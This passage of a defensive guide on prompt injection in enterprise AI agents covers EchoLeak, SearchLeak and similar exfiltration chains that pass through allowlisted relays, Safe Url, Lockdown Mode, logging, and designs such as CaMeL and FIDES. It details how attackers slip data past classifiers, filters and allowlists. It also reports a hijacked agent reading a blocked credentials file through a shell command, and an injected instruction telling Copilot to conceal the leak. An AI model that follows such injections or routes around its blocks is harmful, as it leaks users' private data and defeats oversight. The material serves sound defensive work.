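EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email. Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists Microsoft's severity score of 9.3 out of 10. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 and that Microsoft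 knew of no attacks on customers.

Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from public material, without reproducing it. It got past these barriers in turn:

1. A classifier scanned incoming text for injections. The email read like an ordinary request to a colleague, so the classifier missed it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. No barrier separated strangers' mail from the firm's own documents.
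3. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one.
4. The browser loaded images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address given to it, so it passed the stolen data on to the attacker's server.

The employee might have seen a broken image. The email had also told Copilot not to mention it, so nothing in the answer pointed to the cause.

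The easiest single fix would probably have been to stop Copilot's chat window from loading images from addresses the model had written. Microsoft did something similar in Bing Chat in May 2023, after the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak there, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. Users would have lost some images, and the attacker could still have used the link to extract data, but only if someone clicked it.

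Removing the Teams service from the approved list would have been an even smaller change. It would have stopped this attack, but any other approved service that fetches addresses on request would have stayed on the list.

Keeping strangers' emails out of answers about internal projects would have been more thorough. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak "fails by design" under such a rule, although their chart of defences, which is theoretical, marks the rule as failing against the automatic leak. The text is more convincing, because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never reads. But the rule would also prevent Dana from asking Copilot to compare a new customer's enquiry with the firm's delivery schedule, which is much of the reason to have Copilot.

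### Approved destinations that pass data on

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that used the same kind of relay as EchoLeak a year earlier. It began when an employee clicked a link to Microsoft's own site. The link contained a prompt that made Copilot search the employee's mail and put what it found into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned image code into plain text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished its answer, when the browser had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, an approved domain, whose image search then fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft assigned the flaw an identifier on 4 June 2026, according to The Next Web. One of the three ReLeak routes disclosed in December also sent data out through Bing, according to the Brazilian site Nexo Causal.

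Willison has collected many similar cases. The table adds SearchLeak to four of them from 2026.

| Product | Month | What the rules allowed | How the data reached the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman, a mail assistant | January | Images from Google's documents domain | A Google Form saved the data in the image address |
| Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office agent | January | Requests to Anthropic's own servers | The agent uploaded files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
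| Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's office agent | May | Email to the user's own inbox without approval | Images in the email loaded when the user opened it |
| Copilot Enterprise Search | June | Images from Bing | Bing fetched the attacker's address |
| Claude's web-fetching tool | July | Links on pages it had already opened | The sequence of links spelled out the data |

Researchers found all five, and none is evidence that criminals stole data. But all these products already restricted where data could go, so a buyer learns little from a vendor saying its product has an allowlist.

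Taler advises security teams to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible leak. The other cases suggest three more checks for each approved domain. The first is whether a stranger can open an account there and collect what the agent uploads, as is possible with Google Forms and Anthropic's servers. The second is whether the site redirects visitors elsewhere. Tenable's *TRA-2025-06* (2025) reports that an earlier version of ChatGPT's link check always approved Bing, whose search links forward visitors to other sites. The third is whether the domain still belongs to its original owner, which was not true of a domain on Salesforce's list.

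A company's good reputation doesn't guarantee that its domain is safe to approve, either. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company said this was part of its anti-abuse measures and that it would stop. Many firms would have approved a large cloud provider's domain without much thought.

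If the agent needs a site where anyone can have an account, the firm can restrict which account the agent uses as well as which domains it can reach. For example, a gateway could let the agent upload files to Anthropic only with the firm's own key, which would have blocked the Claude Cowork attack. A list of allowed domains helps even on its own, because the attacker must then find a relay among a few dozen sites instead of using any server on the internet.

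### How Safe Url checks an address

OpenAI took a different approach with Safe Url, a check on the web addresses that ChatGPT loads. In OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), the company explains that lists of trusted sites have two weaknesses. Trusted sites can redirect to untrusted ones, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. Safe Url therefore asks whether the exact address was already public:

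1. A crawler collects addresses from the public web, as a search engine does. It has no access to anyone's conversations, so the addresses it finds can't contain data taken from them.
2. When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, software looks for an exact match in the crawler's index.
3. If there is a match, the page or image loads.
4. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another source or shows the user a warning that the address may contain information from the conversation.

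An address with Dana's contract price at the end would fail at step 2, because nobody had published that address before the attack. The attacker's home page might pass, but requesting it would not reveal the price.

In a post on Embrace The Red, Rehberger summarises OpenAI's technical paper about the check and adds that, as far as he knows, ChatGPT also trusts an address for the rest of the session once the user has typed it. This is convenient, but a firm that copies the design has to apply the exception only to addresses the user actually typed. Many applications paste outside text into the user's message, and every address in that text would otherwise be trusted.

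The check will also stop some legitimate requests, because parcel-tracking pages, private sharing links and new pages often have addresses that no crawler has seen. Users have to approve each of these or do without it.

The check can still let data out slowly. OpenAI's paper and Rehberger both describe an attacker who has 36 public pages, one for each letter and digit, and tells the agent to open them in an order that spells out a secret. A 16-character password takes only 16 page loads, while a 20,000-character price list takes 20,000, which would be easy to notice. Safe Url is therefore much better at protecting long documents than passwords. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from requesting the same page twice in a session, so that an attacker would need many more pages. Limiting page loads per session would also help, but it would somewhat hinder long research tasks.

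Claude's web-fetching tool used to open only addresses that came from the user or from search results, plus links on pages it had already fetched. According to Willison, Ayush Paul built a site with alphabetical links that led Claude to leak the user's name, home city and employer by spelling them out. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. The developer version of the tool also accepts a list of allowed domains, so a firm that can't crawl the web itself can restrict both where addresses come from and which domains they lead to.

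Even a good check protects only the places where developers have installed it. OpenAI introduced the first version of its check in December 2023, but Rehberger found that the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. PromptArmor reports in *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* that Atlassian's assistant Rovo leaked data despite an organisation-wide control on web search. A firm should test each app and feature that its employees use, because a setting may not cover every request that its name suggests.

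### Sandboxes and Lockdown Mode

Code is harder to check than a single address because a program can open connections in many ways. The usual safeguard is a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can calculate and edit files but can't reach the network. This works for an agent that analyses an uploaded spreadsheet, but not for a coding agent that has to install packages, unless the firm keeps approved copies of them on an internal server.

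According to OpenAI, the sandbox for small applications built by ChatGPT detects unexpected communication and asks the user for consent. This keeps more features working than a complete block would, but a persuasive injection can prime the user beforehand to agree. A complete block doesn't depend on the user, but it needs testing. AIAIAI.FYI reported that the ReLeak researchers got data out of a Copilot sandbox that was supposed to have no outbound traffic.

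Lockdown Mode applies the same idea to most of ChatGPT. OpenAI first announced it in February 2026, and by June it was reaching personal accounts, including free ones, according to Willison (2026), who thought it looked "really good". OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, lists what changes:

- ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so an address it opens never reaches the attacker's server. Search results may be out of date or missing.
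- It may not show images in ordinary answers, and it can't download files for analysis. Users can still upload files and generate images.
- Deep research and agent mode are off.
- Users can't give code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace, access to the network.

The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Company workspaces also keep their connected apps unless an administrator disables them, and these apps account for much of the remaining risk. OpenAI rates actions that read from trusted apps as medium risk. It advises against actions that write to an app unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the result. Posting to a support ticket that the customer can read would fail that test, and the tokens in the Supabase case escaped through such a post.

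OpenAI says Lockdown Mode isn't meant for everyone. At Dana's firm, it would make sense for the people who handle payroll or acquisitions, who could still summarise uploaded contracts. A sales team that researches customers online would lose a lot. Users with personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat. They are most likely to do so when a task needs the web, which is also when an injection could send data out.

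### What to log

Some leaks will get through, so the firm also needs to detect them. Checking the agent's final answer is a poor way to do this. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) put injections into the titles and descriptions of web pages, which an agent reads when it generates a link preview. In 480 runs, the agent sent out private data about 89% of the time, and checks on its final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks. The agent used a small model, so the 89% figure is weak evidence about current products. The problem with checking answers doesn't depend on the model, because the data leaves in a request that doesn't appear in the answer.

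| What to record | What it helps to establish |
| --- | --- |
| Each email, page and file the agent read, with its origin | Where the injection came in |
| Each tool call with its full arguments, including refused calls | What the attacker tried to do |
| Each outbound request with its full address and size | What may have left |
| The account or token used for each action | What to revoke |
| Each change to the agent's long-term memory | Whether the injection is still active |

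These entries need a shared session number, so that an investigator can connect the email that arrived at 9:02 with the request that left at 9:03. The log will itself contain private data, and should be stored where the agent can't read or edit it.

When a provider hosts the agent, the firm using it may not have the most important log entries. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's deep research feature, the stolen Gmail data left from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that both the user's browser and their company's monitoring might have no record of it. Before buying a hosted agent, a firm should ask which logs the provider shares.

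Data theft can look normal even in a complete log. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an attack on the consumer version of Copilot in which the assistant read a connected Gmail account, encoded the text and added it to the address of a page it was told to summarise. On the network, the request looked like any other page request from Copilot. The encoding also helps the data get past filters that search for passwords or keys.

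Alarms on unusual requests therefore produce many false positives. Suppose Dana's assistant makes 50,000 outbound requests a year and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. At ten minutes per review, somebody has to spend about 83 hours a year checking 500 false alarms, when there would be only about one hijack a year under the invented numbers used earlier.

Decoys give far fewer false alarms. The firm can add a fake customer record to Dana's archive containing a password or web address that appears nowhere else. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use is strong evidence of a leak. According to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), the security company Dragos sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique decoy web addresses and credentials in 2026, and third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos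 attributes this to compromised providers and poor data handling. No control on the customer's own agent would have stopped either. A decoy reveals a leak only if the thief takes and uses it, and the real data may already have been stolen by then.

Refused tool calls can give an earlier warning. An attacker who doesn't know the firm's setup may need several attempts to find a tool that works or an address the rules allow, and each failure creates a record before any data leaves. A hijacked agent may also look for a way around a block by itself. In an attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity that Willison describes, the model failed twice to open a protected credentials file, then read it with a shell command. An alert on the second refusal could have stopped the session in time.

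The log should separate calls that a rule refused from calls that failed because a service was down, since agents often run into ordinary errors. Refused calls are a less useful sign of an attack in a permissive system, because it refuses very little. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the same product may also succeed at the first attempt, leaving no refused calls in the log.

### Revoking access after a leak

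Attackers often steal something that gives access to more data. The firm can cancel that access, though it can't take back data they already have, such as a price list. In the Copilot Cowork attack, the images could leak download links that open OneDrive files without a login. Suppose a thief uses such links, or a stolen token, to copy 200 files an hour. Revoking access after ten minutes would limit the loss to about 33 files, compared with 2,400 if the attack started in the evening and nobody responded for 12 hours.

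Automatic revocation is therefore worth considering for alarms that are rarely wrong, such as the use of a decoy. The software could suspend the agent's tokens first and leave a person to investigate. A false alarm would then leave Dana without her assistant for a morning. Short-lived tokens and download links limit the loss even if nobody notices the theft. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key is worth little.

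Changing passwords may not end the attack, because the malicious email is still in the mailbox and the assistant could read it again. In CoSnitch, an injection could also write instructions into Copilot's long-term memory, where they survived password changes and revoked sessions until the user deleted them. The response plan should include removing the original message, checking the agent's memory, and confirming that the old credentials no longer work. Cline's developers learned to confirm this after revoking the wrong token.

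A firm can't count on the vendor to close an exfiltration route quickly. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and the patches arrived about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. Until a patch arrives, the customer's main options are to disconnect data sources or switch off the affected feature, so it helps to know in advance who has the authority to do either.

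## Architectures that keep untrusted text away from powerful actions

EchoLeak was possible because one model could read a stranger's email, open the firm's files and send data out. A firm can design its agent so that no single model can do all three. The damage then depends much less on whether an injection fools a model.

### The Rule of Two

The simplest design of this kind is Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which concerns three properties an agent can have:

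- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of three abilities in any one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Meta intends the limit to last until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. The rule is stricter than Willison's lethal trifecta because the third ability includes changes inside the firm as well as outgoing messages. An assistant that reads strangers' mail, sees the accounts and can pay invoices breaks the rule even if it has no way to send data out.

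Meta works through the three permitted configurations with a mail assistant and gives another agent as an example of each.

| Properties | Mail assistant | Other example | What an attacker might still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Reads all mail, but writes only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | Travel assistant that asks before booking | Falsify a summary or mislead a trusted recipient |
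| A and C | Works in a test environment without real mail | Research agent in a browser with no saved logins | Send spam or submit false forms |
| B and C | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Internal coding agent that filters its sources by author | Write from a trusted sender's stolen account |

Only the combination of A and B would work for Dana's morning summary, because the assistant needs B to read the mailbox and A to include enquiries from new customers.

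The mail assistant with A and B can still write to trusted recipients, so it still has some of C. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) warns that an injection could make such an assistant email a coworker, asking them to approve something dangerous or ignore an alert. Limiting the assistant to a list of internal recipients would prevent the theft of Dana's prices, but it would not block that kind of email.

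An agent may change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C, browses the web, and then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because the web pages are still in the model's context. If the agent could communicate again, an instruction on one of those pages could make it send internal data out. Starting a new session with an empty context removes the problem.

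Some tasks need all three properties in one session. For example, Dana might ask the assistant to answer a stranger's question using past contracts. Meta says such an agent should not act autonomously, and requires human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Human approval may be the weakest part of the rule, given how few dangerous commands the paid testers caught. Meta also warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

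Meta also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers, and that it supplements least privilege without replacing it. The rule is particularly unsuited to agents that run in the background, because nobody is there to approve their actions.

### Dropping to the author's privileges

The Rule of Two treats all untrusted text alike, while the rule of thumb that David C repeats takes into account who wrote it. Under that rule, a model drops to the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

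Suppose Priya in logistics is allowed to see the delivery schedule but not the contracts. While her email is in the assistant's context, the same limits apply to the assistant. If it then opens a stranger's email, it keeps only the privileges that Priya and the stranger share, which allow little more than sending Dana a message. It can still write Dana's summary. The stranger gains almost nothing by putting an injection in the email, since they could have written to Dana directly, although she may trust a summary more than a stranger's email.

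To apply this rule, the firm has to know who wrote each passage. That is difficult with forwarded messages, which have several authors, and with forged sender addresses. The assistant also can do almost nothing once it reads a public web page, until a new session starts. An agent would be more useful if it kept its privileges and a separate component read the untrusted text.

### Two models and a program

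*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents. For example, the privileged model can call an email tool with the variable as the recipient, and the software fills in the address when it makes the call.

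This protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. If the quarantined model puts the attacker's address in the variable, the email goes to the attacker.

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, addresses that weakness. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of seeing "alarmingly little progress". The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request alone. According to TechSpot, an interpreter runs this program, written in a stripped-down version of Python, and traces where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy and can block the call or ask the user.

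Suppose Dana asks the assistant to send the current price list to the address that Marta, a customer, gives in her latest email. The program might look like this:

```
email = latest_email(sender="Marta")
address = ask_quarantined("Where should the list go?", email, type=EmailAddress)
prices = open_file("current price list")
send_email(to=address, attachment=prices)
```

Marta's email quotes an older message from an attacker, who hid two instructions in it. One is to forward all mail about contract prices to the attacker, and the other is to give the attacker's address as Marta's. The request then runs as follows:

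1. The privileged model writes the four lines before anything opens the email, so the injection can't change them.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and records that it came from outside the firm.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and obeys the injection. It can't forward anything because it has no tools, but it can return the attacker's address, which is a valid answer to the question.
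4. The interpreter stores the address with a note that it came from Marta's email. It opens the price list, which only sales staff and current customers may read.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks whether the recipient may read the attachment. The attacker's address belongs to no customer, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks Dana.

The basic dual-model design has no fifth step and would have sent the prices. CaMeL stops the theft unless Dana approves it without looking. It would also stop a legitimate request if Marta had just changed her address.

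Writing the program in advance limits which tasks the agent can complete. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls a task data independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. Sending Priya the three latest emails is such a task. Completing everything on today's to-do list is not, because the agent has to read the list before it can choose its tools. The privileged model can write branches for predictable cases, but they can't cover everything a to-do list might contain.

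### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as implementations of the dual-model pattern. But in FIDES, the planning model still chooses each step after seeing the result of the last, as an ordinary agent does.

FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, if Dana, Priya and Tom may read a contract, and Priya, Tom and Lee may read a forecast, only Priya and Tom may read a text that draws on both.

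Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for tool calls:

- **Integrity:** a call with consequences may run only if trusted data produced both the decision to make it and its arguments.
- **Confidentiality:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

With the confidentiality policy alone, an injection could still delete Dana's mail, but it couldn't send the price list to a stranger. If the firm enforced only the integrity policy, the agent could still disclose private data, but only in response to a trusted request, so the disclosure was presumably intended. A firm can also relax the integrity policy for particular arguments. For example, it might require a trusted recipient for a chat message but let the text draw on a web search.

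If untrusted text entered the planning model's context, every later decision would be untrusted and the policies would block most useful actions. FIDES therefore stores a tool result in a variable whenever adding it to the context would make the context's labels stricter, and leaves other results visible to the model. CaMeL's privileged model must plan without seeing any results.

When the next step depends on what is in a variable, the planning model can send a quarantined model a question whose answer must have a fixed form, such as yes or no. An injection can flip the answer to whether an email is a meeting request, but it can't insert an address or a new instruction into that answer. A policy may therefore allow such an answer to influence an action. The limit applies to each answer separately, so an attacker can influence twenty decisions in a task with twenty such questions.

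Costa and colleagues found that the FIDES planner, given suitable policies, stopped every injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. When they turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against FIDES and every other planner they tested. A firm that buys a dual-model product but doesn't write good policies for it should therefore not expect the same protection.

### Six patterns and what each gives up

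Beurer-Kellner and colleagues collected six designs meant to ensure that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, cannot trigger any harmful action. CaMeL is an example of their code-then-execute pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an injection can still do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developers didn't foresee | Nothing through the results, because the model doesn't read them |
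| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Choosing a new step after seeing a result | Change the content of a planned call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Tasks that don't divide by document | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual model | The model with tools handles untrusted text only through variables | Plans that depend on the hidden text | Corrupt a value or a draft |
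| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Steps that the program didn't provide for | Corrupt a value or a draft |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Details of the prompt that the database query didn't capture | Influence which query the model makes |

Context minimisation defends against attacks by the user or in text the user has pasted. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to grant a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a search for current offers, and the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes the reply.

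The patterns differ a lot in how much protection they give. Suppose a file-tidying assistant commits in advance to using only a search command and a move command. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive, because the plan fixes the commands but not the files they act on. With map-reduce, a separate model would read each file and choose a category from a list. An injection in one file could then send that file to the wrong folder but could not affect any other file.

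Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect mail assistants to lose little from a fixed plan, since a stranger's email should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. But when Dana asks for a reply to an attacker's email, the plan already includes a message to the attacker. A hidden instruction could make the drafting model encode private data in that message using invisible characters, without changing the recipient or the sequence of actions she asked for. To prevent this, the firm has to restrict what the drafting model can read, or label the draft with its sources and check the label before sending.

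### What these designs guarantee

CaMeL prevents untrusted text from adding a tool call to the program, and FIDES prevents it from causing a call that the policies forbid. Both guarantees hold however persuasive the injection is, which no training method or detector can offer. But they hold only if every tool call goes through the checking software, the labels are right, and the policy forbids the harmful actions.

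Labels can be wrong from the start. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that these systems normally trust whatever the user enters, including text pasted from a website. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted.

A single policy can also block legitimate actions and allow harmful ones. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines the policy CaMeL uses for bank transfers in AgentDojo. The policy allows a transfer only if the user named the recipient and the recipient is allowed to see all the details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the payee's details come from the bill. If the user asks the agent to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the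 price online. A web page with injected instructions could raise the amount, and the policy would allow the transfer because it checks only the recipient.

The guarantee does not cover false text, and CaMeL explicitly does not aim to prevent misleading summaries. If Dana asks for a customer's delivery date and the quarantined model returns the wrong one, she receives it with no warning.

An agent's sequence of actions can also reveal private information. Suppose an agent sends a harmless message if a contract is worth more than $1 million and sends nothing otherwise. The message contains no private data, but a recipient who knows the rule can infer from its arrival that the contract exceeds $1 million. FIDES doesn't prevent such indirect leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing them would mean blocking almost all outside communication after the agent had read a secret. Narisetty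 and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system, one of which uses errors that an attacker triggers.

These guarantees change how much a firm saves by lowering its hijack rate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that label checks cut the expected theft loss at Dana's firm from $100,000 to $5,000 a year. A $10,000 detector that halves successful injections would then save only $2,500 of theft. To pay for itself, it would also have to prevent $7,500 of damage from false summaries and altered values, so that damage must already cost the firm at least $15,000 a year.

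### A precise definition of security

A useful agent discloses some private data on purpose, so it is hard to define when an injection has caused a leak. The strictest traditional definition, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the private data. A calendar assistant would fail that test every time it told someone when its owner is free.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both have the same plan and the same software checking their actions, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in untrusted text. A pair of secrets leaks if the attacker supplies the same text with each secret and sees different results. The real agent is relatively secure if every pair of secrets that leaks from it also leaks from the reference agent for some text the attacker could supply.

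Suppose an assistant sends its owner's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. Under this definition, an injection that makes the assistant also send a password-reset code causes a leak, because no email could get the code from the reference agent. An injection that makes it send only the calendar does not, because the attacker could have got the calendar by asking for a meeting.

Dongol used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove verdicts for 25 small example agents. Several of these verdicts are relevant to rules that firms use.

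| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove web access when the agent first reads outside text | Secure | The injected request comes too late |
| Remove sending after the agent reads an email but before it opens a secret | Leaks | The agent may already hold private data from an earlier session |
| Let the user approve the next message, whatever it contains | Leaks | The injected message can use up the approval |
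| Let the user approve the exact message | Secure, except for timing | The attacker can send only what the user approved |
| Allow one message per run, with the reply sent after reading | Leaks | The injected message can go first |
| Label data, but not the choices that depend on it | Leaks | The agent's choice between sending 0 and 1 reveals private data |

The second row matters for Meta's one-way switch, which also removes the agent's ability to communicate after it has read untrusted pages. The switch is safe only if the agent has no access to private data while it browses. That data includes memories from earlier chats and anything confidential in the user's request.

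The most general result is the fence theorem. If the software responds to the agent's first reading of untrusted text by removing every tool an injection could call, and keeps them removed for the rest of the session, the agent is relatively secure whatever its plan. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single tool call and that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets. It covers the content and order of messages but not their timing. A long-running agent can get its tools back by discarding the old text and starting a fresh session.

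An agent can be relatively secure and still be useless. Software that blocks every action passes the relative security test because the reference agent can't act either. In Dongol's model of a CaMeL-style label check, the check secures the agent against every injection but also blocks the legitimate reply.

The definition can also allow a serious disclosure. Suppose a support agent tells callers whether their guess at a four-digit PIN is right. An injection that reveals the whole PIN passes the test, because an attacker could already tell any two PINs apart with a suitable guess. But a guess normally rules out only one of the 10,000 possible PINs, so the injection discloses far more. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, rejects this case.

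Relative security covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injected payment or deletion that reveals nothing. It also can't be used to assess agents without a fixed plan, or attacker-run tools, such as a search engine that could respond to a query containing private data.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a broader definition. An action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

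- The agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised.
- The action serves that objective.
- The instructions behind it came from an authenticated source.
- The flow of information respects everyone's permissions.

An indirect injection breaks the second and third conditions even if no data leaks. To check those conditions, software would have to identify which part of the context caused the model to act, which nobody can yet do reliably. Siu and colleagues therefore present the checks as ideal functions that real defences can only approximate. Their definition is useful for finding gaps in a defence, while Dongol's can be used to prove that certain leaks are impossible.

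### How the guarantees fared against an adaptive attacker

Proofs apply to a formal model of an agent, so the actual systems also need testing against attackers who know how they work. Narisetty and colleagues note that most published results for CaMeL, FIDES and similar systems come from fixed lists of attacks. Defences inside the language model also did well against fixed lists until Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to those defences.

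Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. They ran it three times with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on parts of AgentDojo. In their adaptive attack, they presented the harmful action as a necessary step that the user had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

| Agent's work | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
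| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Email and calendar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average, which may reflect a weakness in the attack more than the strength of the defence. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The email and calendar tasks add no evidence about Progent, since the small model did not follow those injections even without a defence.

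The test is encouraging but limited. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one adaptive template, and no attack that reaches its goal using only permitted actions, which is the obvious way to defeat this kind of system. They also work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. The test did not include CaMeL or FIDES. Those two systems give an attacker less to exploit than Progent does, because no model rewrites their rules after reading outside text, but their resistance to a determined attacker is still mostly inferred from their design.

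### When the plan has to change

Xiang and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, argue that general-purpose agents can't rely on fixed plans and rules. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch last week's sales from a billing system, but the address in its plan no longer works. An agent with a fixed plan keeps repeating the failed call, while a useful agent would read the current documentation and switch to the new address.

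Debugging is harder still, because each error message determines which file the agent needs next. The privileged model could write branches for a few likely errors, but it can't cover them all, and an attacker may be able to choose which branch the agent takes.

Outside text therefore has to influence the plan, and something has to separate legitimate changes from malicious ones. A simple rule can check that a new address has the right format, but not whether the task requires it. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model has to make some of these decisions. Others require a person's judgment. If Dana asks for a summary of her urgent emails, even a perfect model can't know what she considers urgent without asking her.

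This seems to undermine the case for architecture, since an injection can also manipulate a model that judges security decisions. Xiang and colleagues reply that the architecture still controls what the judging model receives and what it may decide. In the billing example, the model would receive the user's task, the current plan and the proposed new address, but none of the web page the address came from. It would only have to decide whether the change fits the task, which is a much narrower job than resisting any instruction in any text, and researchers could train a model specifically for it.

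Xiang and colleagues also suggest having a model write a strict check for each result. For a request to find a company's fourth-quarter revenue, the check might accept only a number from the revenue column of a table and ignore all other text on the page. They accept that none of this gives a formal guarantee, but they aim to make easy attacks fail and difficult ones require substantial resources.

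The reply is reasonable, but their paper reports no experiments. A proposed change can also contain text the attacker chose, and a judge might well have approved the misleading package address in the attack on Cline. Xiang and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a bug report contains instructions for a coding agent to download and run a script. They say such a case may need human judgement or a company rule.

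Their argument is about general-purpose agents, but many firms also use agents for narrow, repetitive jobs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend agents that can do only particular tasks. Benchmarks don't show how much work such agents could cover. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy, which makes fixed plans look better than they would in a changing environment.

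A firm can check its logs to see how often an agent chose a tool because of something it had just read. Dana's morning summary probably uses the same few tool calls every day, so it would lose little under a fixed plan. A debugging agent couldn't do its job that way, because it changes course after almost every test.

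## What defences cost in completed work

A fixed plan suits some jobs and not others, so tests have to measure how much a defence reduces completed work on particular kinds of task. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested 13 existing defences and one of their own on four benchmarks in *RATION*. Most of the team works at Perplexity, an AI search company, or at Purdue University.

Three numbers are reported for each defence. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. Utility under attack is the share of those runs in which it completes the user's task. An agent can do both in one run, so these two rates can add up to more than 100%. Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking.

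Benign utility should count most for an ordinary firm, because the benchmarks put an injection in every attacked run, while few of the firm's own sessions are likely to contain one. If one session in 100 contained an injection, raising utility under attack by 20 points would increase the share of work completed by only 0.2 points, while losing 20 points of benign utility would reduce it by almost 20.

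### The benchmarks

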